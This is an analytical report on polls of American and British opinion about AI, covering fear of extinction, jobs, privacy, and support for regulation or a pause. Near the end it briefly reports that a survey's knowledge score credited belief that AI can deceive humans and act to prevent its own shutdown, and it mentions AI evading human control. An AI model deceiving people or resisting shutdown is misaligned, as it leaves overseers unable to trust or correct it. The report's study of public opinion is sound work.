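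AI seems to have become a more common answer over the past decade. In Britain, YouGov has asked people to pick up to three causes of human extinction since 2016, when 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden jump in the year that ChatGPT and the extinction warnings were in the news. Rethink Priorities puts the 2023 figure at about 17%, close to the American figure for 2025.

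### How firmly people hold the fear

These polls may show that fear of extinction from AI is real and widespread. Nearly half of Americans expressed it in 2023, under two versions of the questionnaire, and again three years later. But it may also be that most people have never given the matter much thought and are only agreeing that a pollster's statement sounds frightening.

Some people will express concern about almost any danger, and polling on implausible ones helps estimate how many. In April 2023, YouGov found that 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes it listed. If automatic agreement accounts for roughly 10 to 25 points of the 46% concerned about AI, the remaining 21 to 36 points reflect something more specific. This is only a sketch, since some people sincerely fear aliens. Concern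 about AI also fell less sharply when people had to pick the most likely causes. AI went from 46% to 16%, while aliens went from 25% to 2%, and a zombie apocalypse got 3%.

Other answers in the same polls are hard to reconcile with firm beliefs. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. So at least 23% expressed a specific fear of extinction after not expressing a general one. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. A simpler explanation may be that a named cause gives people something to picture.

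The Yahoo/YouGov poll contains a clearer contradiction. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have given both answers. People can easily give both if they use "somewhat likely" to mean "could happen", but then many of the 53% who said AI was likely to destroy humanity also meant only that it could happen.

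Unprompted answers are the hardest test for the first reading. In its 2024 study, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear weapons. When YouGov included AI in a list of options, roughly twice the share chose it, while a smaller share chose climate change. Nine percent is still a substantial group, but it is far below 45%. The American figure could differ.

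A steady total from one survey to the next proves little, because the total would also hardly change if everyone answered at random. The ten-point fall and recovery are better evidence that people were responding to something.

A stricter test is whether individuals give the same answer twice. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction in its two waves of 2026, but its panelists' answers about AI's impact on the country were almost as consistent (a correlation of 0.64) as their reports of how often they used AI (0.66), though some people's use will really have changed. General opinions about AI are therefore not just random answers. Views on extinction may well be less consistent, because most people have less reason to think about it.

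One of the better arguments for taking the fear seriously is that it is more common among people who use AI often or say they know a great deal about it. If the fear came mainly from ignorance, these people should worry less than others. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, the share was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the overall figure.

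In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Pew's 2023 results on general concern about AI showed the opposite pattern, with older people more worried, so the extinction question measures something other than general unease about AI. YouGov found similar age gaps for asteroids and alien invasion, but none for nuclear weapons or world war. Part of the gap on AI may exist because young people are more willing to take unusual catastrophes seriously, and they also use AI more.

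On balance, the second reading explains most of the 45%. Perhaps a tenth to a sixth of the public regards AI as a leading threat to human survival. The others who say they are concerned probably mean it, but they would rarely have brought it up without being asked.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics of the extinction warnings argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the technology companies. Opinion polls can't easily test these claims.

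Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

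The participants then rated AI's risks. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved their ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
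| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. In February they raised one, possibly because bad news about AI made people think worse of it in general. That effect was smaller in June and no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

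The one result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). June was the better test because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each of them rated every statement, whereas those in May rated one statement of each kind. Based on the June figures, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is very unlikely.

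The study's title slightly overstates this evidence. Participants were volunteers on a research platform who read five headlines and gave their ratings in the same session, which is very different from following the news for a year. YouGov's polls cover a longer period and are consistent with the study's finding. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, and the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. These polls can't show that either worry caused the other.

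Critics could also reply that newspaper readers were never their main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether they apply to institutions. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a regulator with a fixed staff or a foundation with a fixed budget has to take time or money from one to spend it on the other.

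## Jobs, privacy and other harms people expect

When pollsters ask the same people about several dangers, extinction comes last. In June 2025, YouGov found that 63% of adults were very concerned about AI spreading misleading deepfakes and 16% about it ending the human race. The published results give no comparable figure for privacy or the job market. The nearest substitute is YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which covers technology in general.

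| Share "very concerned" | AI, June 2025 | All technology, Feb–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (AI) or misinformation (technology) | 63% | 63% |
| Personal privacy | – | 54% |
| Dependence on technology | 50% | – |
| Children's development | – | 50% |
| Creativity | 49% | 23% |
| Face-to-face contact (AI) or social relationships (technology) | 46% | 27% |
| The job market | – | 30% |
| The end of the human race | 16% | 14% |

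The figures can safely be compared only within a column, because YouGov worded the two sets of items differently. It described the AI harms as losses, such as a "diminishment of human creativity and drive", but for technology it listed only areas of life, such as "creativity and the arts". Technology can do good in many of those areas, and 46% of people in the second survey thought it had helped their own creativity. So the 30% for the job market probably understates how many people would be very concerned about AI destroying jobs.

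Extinction also comes last if the count includes people who were only somewhat concerned. In the technology survey, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 62% about the job market and 41% about the end of humanity. Of the 25 effects on YouGov's list, the effect on dating worried people least, but 20% were still very concerned about it, six points more than for extinction. Concern also depends on how likely a harm seems, so people don't necessarily think deepfakes or effects on dating are worse than extinction.

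Annenberg asked about AI alone and included privacy and jobs, but not extinction. In June and July 2026, 69% of its panel expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security over the next ten years. The figure was 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs and 51% for the accuracy of online news. In the spring wave, which covered other areas, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one, so these respondents probably weren't giving negative answers out of habit.

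### Fewer jobs for the country

Most Americans expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, and the share grew between 2024 and 2026.

| Pollster | Period asked about | Share expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Next 20 years | 2024: 64%; June 2026: 71% |
| Gallup and Bentley | Next 10 years | Before 2025: 75%; 2025: 73%; 2026: 79% |
| Quinnipiac University | None | Apr 2025: 56%; Mar 2026: 70% |
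| YouGov | None | Feb 2026: 63%; Mar–Apr 2026: 64% |

The seven-point rise that Pew Research Center found is well beyond what chance would explain. Gallup recorded a six-point rise in a single year, but its 2026 figure is only four points above its readings before 2025. More people expect job losses within 10 years in Gallup's polling than within 20 years in Pew's, probably because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 14% did. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer in 2026, 83% expected fewer jobs.

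Quinnipiac University recorded the largest change, as it did for general worry. This time the share without an opinion fell by only two points, while the shares expecting more jobs and expecting no difference fell by six points each, so some people must have changed their minds.

Much of this shift may have happened between April and September 2025. Quinnipiac's earlier poll was in April, and YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in the share expecting fewer jobs. This inference is tentative because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and YouGov used an opt-in panel, so their results may not be comparable.

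Views on AI and jobs changed most among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while it rose only three points among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup found that the share among adults under 30 rose from 62% to 75% in the year to 2026, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Young adults used to be more hopeful about jobs than people in mid-career, but by 2026 the two groups had roughly similar views.

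### Fear for one's own job

Far fewer workers fear for their own jobs. The table shows the share of employed people who were worried or at least somewhat concerned.

| Pollster | What people feared | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Technology will make their job obsolete | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI may make their job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| YouGov | AI will cost them their job or cut their hours or salary | 35% | 35% | 36% |
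| Annenberg | AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours | – | – | 41% |

Saad (2026) reports the 2026 Gallup figure in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, and the news agency dpa-AFX (2026) described it as a new high. Worry grew among workers with and without a college education, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the survey. Sanders (2026) reports that a separate Gallup poll in February also found more alarm about new technologies replacing people's jobs.

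The size of Gallup's rise is uncertain. Gallup (2023) asked the question of just 491 workers in August 2023. With two samples of that size, the margin of error for a change is 5 or 6 points, so a measured rise of seven points is probably real but could be as small as one or two. The size of the rise also depends on the starting year, because both Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded their lowest figures in 2025. Compared with 2023, worry in 2026 was only five points higher in Gallup's polls and six in Quinnipiac's.

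YouGov's series looks flat, with readings of 35% and 34% in 2024 as well, but it contradicts the others less than it seems to. The spring 2026 survey included only about 500 employed people, so a comparison with 2025 could miss a rise of up to about seven points. YouGov also asks about a wider range of harms. A worker who feared shorter hours in 2023 and later came to fear losing the job altogether would count as worried both times, so her added fear wouldn't raise YouGov's figure.

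That wider wording probably explains why YouGov and Annenberg report higher figures than the two pollsters who ask about jobs becoming obsolete. Annenberg's 41% excludes the 30% of adults who said they weren't working. Its published figure, for all adults, is 29%.

In Gallup's 2023 poll, more workers worried about losing benefits (31%) and about lower wages (24%) than about the threat of technology. About as many worried about being laid off for any reason (20%) as about technology.

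### Why the country looks worse off than oneself

In 2026, about seven in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while between a quarter and two fifths of workers worried about their own. These results are compatible, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

The questions also cover different periods. Pew asks about the next 20 years, whereas Gallup asks workers what they fear "in the near future". A 60-year-old accountant could expect AI to do most accounting by 2046 without fearing for her own job, because she will have retired by then. People can also predict fewer jobs without feeling worried.

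Part of the gap remains when both questions ask for a forecast and neither sets a deadline. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 41% of employed people thought it would do so in their own industry. The industry question left out people without jobs, which may account for some of the difference. 11% expected AI to have no effect on jobs nationally, compared with 31% for their own industry.

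One reason may be that people know their own work in detail, including the parts a machine would struggle with, but know other people's work mostly from the news. Another is that people tend to think well of themselves. In YouGov's technology survey, 58% trusted themselves "a great deal" to use technology responsibly, and 10% trusted "individual people" that much.

Outside the workplace, people are also more likely to expect AI to have negative effects on society than on their own lives. In the spring 2026 survey, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected them on their own life, while 31% expected positive effects in each case. Gottfried and colleagues found a smaller difference when people were asked about a 20-year period, with 40% expecting a negative impact on society and 31% on themselves.

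What people expect for the country may matter more for politics than what they fear for themselves. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet studied a similar question about the economy in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (1979), which examined elections to Congress from 1956 to 1976. They found that people's own money troubles hardly affected their votes, while their judgement of the national economy did. Later research has mostly supported this, but voters also judge the economy more favourably when their own party is in power, so part of the link comes from party loyalty shaping their judgement.

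If voters respond to AI the same way, the 71% who expect fewer jobs matter more to candidates than the 27% who fear for their own. But the comparison may not hold, because Kinder and Kiewiet's voters were judging the economy's recent performance under a particular government, and job losses expected over 20 years are much harder to blame on anyone. People also don't treat fewer jobs and a worse economy as the same thing. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 45% expected its overall effect on the economy to be negative.

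### Privacy, children and relationships

Privacy is the harm that people expect most consistently. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February whether the increased use of AI would make their personal information more or less secure. Of these, 71% said less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were unsure. Annenberg got a similar result, 69%, four months later with a different question. There are no earlier results for either question, so these polls can't show whether worry about privacy has grown.

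Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people about their data. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm privacy, compared with 68% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. The shares expecting harm to jobs were also close, at 57% and 58%. Heavy users were clearly more hopeful on most other topics. For example, 31% of them expected AI to harm education, compared with 49% of non-users. The two groups also differ greatly on AI's overall impact on the country, so heavy users must be weighing the same dangers to jobs and privacy against larger expected benefits.

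Among adults who don't use chatbots, 54% told Pew that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason. Only lack of interest was more common, at 60%. Privacy's true influence could be smaller, because people may find it easier to cite privacy than to admit that they don't know how to use a chatbot, which 29% gave as a major reason.

Parents' fears are harder to trace, because pollsters have asked different questions about children. Annenberg's 61% concerns children's safety online, and the 50% in YouGov's technology survey concerns how technology, which would include phones and social media, affects children's development. Opinion on education is easier to trace. The share of adults telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by five points,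 and most of the rest of the rise matches a fall in the share with no opinion. Annenberg's 40% for education is much lower, probably because a quarter of its respondents chose a middle answer that Quinnipiac didn't offer.

Many people also expect AI to weaken human abilities. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) describes a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. About half thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and about half thought the same about forming meaningful relationships.

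People who use chatbots seldom report such damage in their own lives. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 15% of users thought chatbots hurt their relationships, 13% thought they helped, and 72% thought they did neither. 43% thought chatbots helped their creativity, and 22% thought they hurt it. The questions about jobs show the same gap between people's views of themselves and of everyone else. This gap doesn't prove that the wider fear is mistaken, since people may not notice a gradual loss of skill, and the fear may be more about children or the future.

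In YouGov's surveys, the share of people who were very concerned rose between March and June 2025 from 45% to 50% for dependence on technology, from 44% to 49% for creativity and from 41% to 46% for face-to-face contact. The share for deepfakes also rose by five points. Each rise is slightly too small to establish a change. Together, the four rises are weaker evidence than four rises from separate samples would be, because a June sample that happened to contain more pessimists would raise all four figures.

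### What people raise unprompted

All the rankings so far depend on which harms the pollster chose to list. In June 2025, Pew also asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks for society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports most of the results, and New Space Economy (2025), a news site, adds the figure for job loss.

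| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those who did |
|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% |
| Loss of control over AI | 17% |
| Crime and other misuse | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |

Loss of control is the closest of these to catastrophe, and about 10% of all adults gave it as their main reason. That figure overstates fear of an AI takeover. Pew's printed example for this category is from a man in his sixties who thinks society will be too slow to regulate AI, and he doesn't mention extinction. Still, some people clearly did have a takeover in mind. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the answers referred to *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two films in which machines kill people.

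Jobs rank surprisingly low, given that large majorities expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But Pew asked only people who thought the risks were high, and recorded only their main reason. A teacher who expects job losses but worries more about her students no longer learning to think would appear only in the first row of the table.

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) surveyed 1,741 voters eight months later, in February 2026. It included an open question about how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered it mentioned job loss or related economic harm, making this the most common theme. Misinformation came second and the decline of human skills third, while a smaller group mentioned water and electricity use.

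Jobs ranked fifth in the earlier poll and first in the later one, but this may reflect differences in the questions rather than a change in opinion. People asked what will change in the next five years will naturally think of work, whereas people asked why AI is risky for society may think first of how people treat each other. Change Research also grouped fears about wealth going to the owners of AI with job loss, which makes that category larger.

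Other collections of open answers put these concerns in different orders. In its August 2025 report, the online pollster Civiqs (2025) groups people's reasons for calling AI unsafe into themes, starting with misinformation and misuse. Jobs come fifth and a "Terminator scenario" seventh. In YouGov's interviews, conducted by an AI, existential risk was seventh of 13 themes, one place above work, and nearly a third of respondents talked about whether AI companies could be trusted. The sample wasn't representative, and people willing to be interviewed by an AI may well think about AI more than most.

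### Whether the balance shifted

Throughout the period, people worried most about ordinary harms. Extinction came last in both of YouGov's rankings, and when people answered in their own words, they mentioned loss of control much less often than the erosion of human abilities. The order of the ordinary harms is much less certain. Privacy leads Annenberg's list, deepfakes lead YouGov's, and jobs can come first or fifth depending on the question.

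There is little sign that concern about catastrophe grew or shrank relative to concern about other harms. Concern about extinction rose after 2024, but so did expectations of job losses in the polls by Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac. YouGov provides the best comparison because it asked about both extinction and jobs in the same surveys. Between June 2025 and the spring of 2026, concern about extinction went from 43% to 45%, and workers' concern about their own jobs from 35% to 36%.

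Among the ordinary harms, the evidence of growing worry is strongest for jobs, though some of that increase was a rebound from 2025, when people were more hopeful. This shows most clearly in YouGov's polling of workers about their own industries. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs there was 48% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 41% in the spring of 2026, which is a rise of 10 points since 2025 but a fall of 7 since 2024. Worry about privacy or children's safety may have grown just as much, but Pew and Annenberg have asked each of their questions on those subjects only once.

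## What polls on regulating or slowing AI show

In polls with very different sponsors, most Americans say the government should do more to regulate AI. How many want AI development stopped is much less clear. In one June 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban was 63% or 21%, depending on what people could choose instead.

### Who asked, and what people answered

Two groups that campaign for tighter rules have published detailed surveys. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. The Future of Life Institute also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

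Gallup has polled with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the 2025 results. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a Fox News poll from May, and Annenberg asked its panel about regulation in both waves of 2026. None of these sponsors is an AI company, and SCSP comes closest to the industry's point of view.

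| Survey | What people could choose | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Regulatory guardrails" or "no regulation" | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | 78% to 8%, with 14% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, Sept–Oct 2025 | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 2,000 adults, text message and online panel | 64% not until it is provably safe, or never |
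| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | US adults, probability panel | 80% to 9%, with 11% not sure |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect public interests or promote innovation | 1,002 registered voters, telephone and text message | 80% to 19% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 1,320 adults, probability panel | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |

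The Future of Life Institute's summary also says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 17% accept the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. This larger group includes people who would leave the matter to normal business processes, so it arguably reflects support for the status quo better, though it is still a small minority.

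### One ban, two results

Three questions in the June survey, whose wording appears in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), asked respondents to compare three policies, two at a time. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research showed that they would be safe. Guardrails would require companies to adopt safety measures, including ones that prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. No regulation would mean no new rules for AI developers, and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.

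| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Voters support a ban by more than three to one in the first row and reject the same ban by three to one in the second. A campaigner could correctly quote the first result, and an AI company the second.

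A ban was the favourite policy of at most 21% of respondents, because anyone who liked it best would have picked it in both of the first two rows. Guardrails were the favourite of at least 44%, because 66% preferred them to a ban and 78% preferred them to no regulation. The AI Policy Institute similarly reads the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably object to this comparison because the guardrails option requires developers to keep AI from evading human control, and nobody may know how to do that for much more powerful systems. If it proved impossible, strict guardrails would amount to a ban. Respondents who assumed the guardrails would work were choosing between a ban and a policy that offered both safety and new technology.

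A third question in the same survey covered nearly the same policy but got a different result, with 82% agreeing that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show that they control them. The statement differs from the ban because "smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's systems", and "should not" doesn't make anything illegal. Still, at least 48% of respondents must have both agreed with the statement and chosen guardrails over a ban.

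In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. People rated each approach separately, and at least 37% must have supported both. They could want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the survey doesn't show which they would pick if they had to choose. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that most would pick regulation.

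### How questions raise and lower support

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, especially if it sounds responsible. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about controlling AI, without giving an opposing argument, and between 82% and 86% agreed. One of these statements combines a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a call for Congress to ensure "this risk is addressed", which is hard to reject after accepting the claim. Other proposals in the survey came with arguments from both supporters and critics, and support for them ranged from 55% to 71%. The proposals themselves also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

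The Bryson Gillette results contain a clearer sign of automatic agreement. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. The group is small, so the contradiction matters more than the exact share.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements can also make the public look more favourable to AI. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 48% of adults agreed in June that they were excited about the possibilities of AI, and 61% agreed that they were anxious about its rise. The same month, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between excitement, concern and a neutral option, and only 18% chose excitement.

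What respondents read before a question can also affect their answers. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute described "superhuman AI" as able to outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, and told respondents that many researchers think it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", so it wasn't one-sided. But many respondents had probably never heard these claims before, so the 64% is best read as the view of people who have just had a short briefing on superhuman AI.

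Rethink Priorities (2023) tested how a question's introduction affects support for the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with three versions of the question, one of which said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told 2,444 adults only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, twice the opposition. Mentioning disagreement probably doesn't explain the lower figure on its own, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing statement, and support was still 60%.

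Results can differ just as much between pollsters who ask nearly the same question. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% favoured a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and found 70% in favour. Attention to AI grew in between, but the two organisations also recruited people differently, and it's impossible to say how much each contributed to the gap.

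Leaving "not sure" out of a question can also push people into giving an opinion. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy will "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". The published answers were "certainly will", "probably will", "probably will not" and "certainly will not", and only about ten people gave none of them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. It seems unlikely that almost everyone in the CBS poll had a settled view on what government policy will achieve, although questions about who should regulate may be harder to answer.

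An unattractive alternative also raises support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute described "no regulation" without mentioning benefits such as faster innovation, and only 8% preferred it to guardrails. Another question in the survey mentioned red tape and slower innovation, and offered "light-touch oversight" as the alternative to a formal safety review. The safety review still won by 68% to 20%, but its majority was ten points smaller than the one for guardrails.

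### When a cost is named

Polls find majorities for caution on AI even when they mention the risk that China could overtake the United States, which politicians often cite when opposing strict rules. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, in which a majority chose stricter rules even when the question said that the United States could lose its lead as a result. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

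People still care about the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reaches that conclusion, and 79% told Gallup that it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of Gallup's respondents must have wanted both that lead and rules that could slow AI down. Many may not believe they would have to choose. The China argument may also persuade few people because they don't expect AI to help much. In Annenberg's spring wave, 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China and 43% expected a negative one, though some may have taken "negative" to mean fiercer competition.

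Gallup's 80% also needs careful interpretation because the question was about *maintaining* rules, which makes the cautious answer sound like leaving things as they are. The question also combined AI safety with data security. Loss of privacy is the harm people most consistently expect from AI, so some of the 80% may have been thinking of stolen data rather than dangerous models. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep.

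The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland presented the case against regulation more fully in a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that rules could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still ended up favouring five proposals before Congress for regulating AI.

A specific cost in dollars can reduce support much more than a vague loss of innovation. The polling site FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that 37% of respondents supported building a data centre in their area. Nearly a third of these supporters changed their minds if it would cost local households $5 a month, leaving roughly 25% of all respondents in favour. At $50 a month, only a third of the original supporters remained, or roughly 12% of all respondents. These are costs of building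 AI infrastructure, not of regulating AI, but a similarly concrete cost might well reduce support for AI rules.

Arguments about jobs can have a large effect too. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow or halt the construction of data centres. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports a test of that position against an argument that data centres bring local jobs and help the country compete with China. A call to slow or stop construction beat this argument by only 4 points, while a call to keep building but protect consumers and the environment beat it by 44.

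Slower medical progress may be the hardest consequence of a pause for its supporters to accept. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than for any other benefit. A pause could delay such cures, but respondents could support one without saying they would accept the delay. A fairer question would be whether they would still want a pause if it meant waiting, say, five more years for a cancer treatment.

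### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-makers

Most people who want the government to regulate AI don't expect it to do it well. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the CBS News poll, 67% of adults thought government policy probably or certainly won't ensure appropriate use of AI, including 47% who said "probably".

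Pew's five-point rise combines opposite changes in the two parties. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office rather than the government's technical ability. A Fox News poll from January 2026 fits this explanation. According to Fox News, the main groups with majority confidence in the government regulating AI were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, Republican men and very conservative voters.

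People can have little confidence in the government to regulate AI and still support regulation, because anyone who thinks it has done too little has reason to doubt that it will do enough. In Quinnipiac (2026), 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Many of these people may distrust the government because it has not acted, and want more rules for the same reason.

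People also have to compare the government with the alternative, often the companies themselves. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 16% told Gallup that each company should be allowed to make its own rules, while 54% wanted the government to make rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set (people could choose more than one answer). For safety tests, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. People who wanted to maintain the rules also tended to distrust AI itself. According to Vigers and Lall, 30% of them trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible.

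A law that names a regulator may be less popular than regulation in general. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 59% supported having government experts test advanced models for national security risks, the lowest support among its eight questions on federal oversight. Support was 56% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Democrats may have been thinking of the Trump administration running the tests, but the mention of national security could also explain the gap.

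### The advocates' reply

Groups that campaign for stricter rules can argue that majorities support regulation in too many polls for any single wording to explain the result. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, several of which included opposing arguments, and support was at least 59% each time. Republicans are usually wary of regulation, but 79% of them favoured maintaining safety rules in Gallup's poll and 77% put protecting the public ahead of innovation in Fox News' poll.

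There is also little sign that the sponsors' own views inflated the results. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government should focus more on reviewing AI's safety or on AI's opportunities, respondents chose safety by 69% to 19%, a smaller lead than the cautious side had in the Gallup and Fox News polls. The AI Policy Institute's sample may understate support for regulation. Only 41% of its respondents aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, whereas Pew found almost no gap between the youngest and oldest adults that June. The young voters in the sample also supported regulation less than older ones did, so if they were less worried about AI than young voters generally are, they lowered overall support.

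Another of the advocates' arguments, that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards, is weaker. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose survey found that 71% of people with high knowledge scores opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those with low scores. But the score partly measures belief in alarming facts about AI, because people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe these things would be expected to want more caution. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

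Annenberg's question is some of the best evidence for the advocates, because it comes from a probability panel, offers a middle answer and describes no particular danger. Among respondents, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, and only 8% said it had done too much. Support for more regulation is broad, but someone who wants companies to label AI-generated images and someone who wants a worldwide ban on superhuman AI would both answer "too little".

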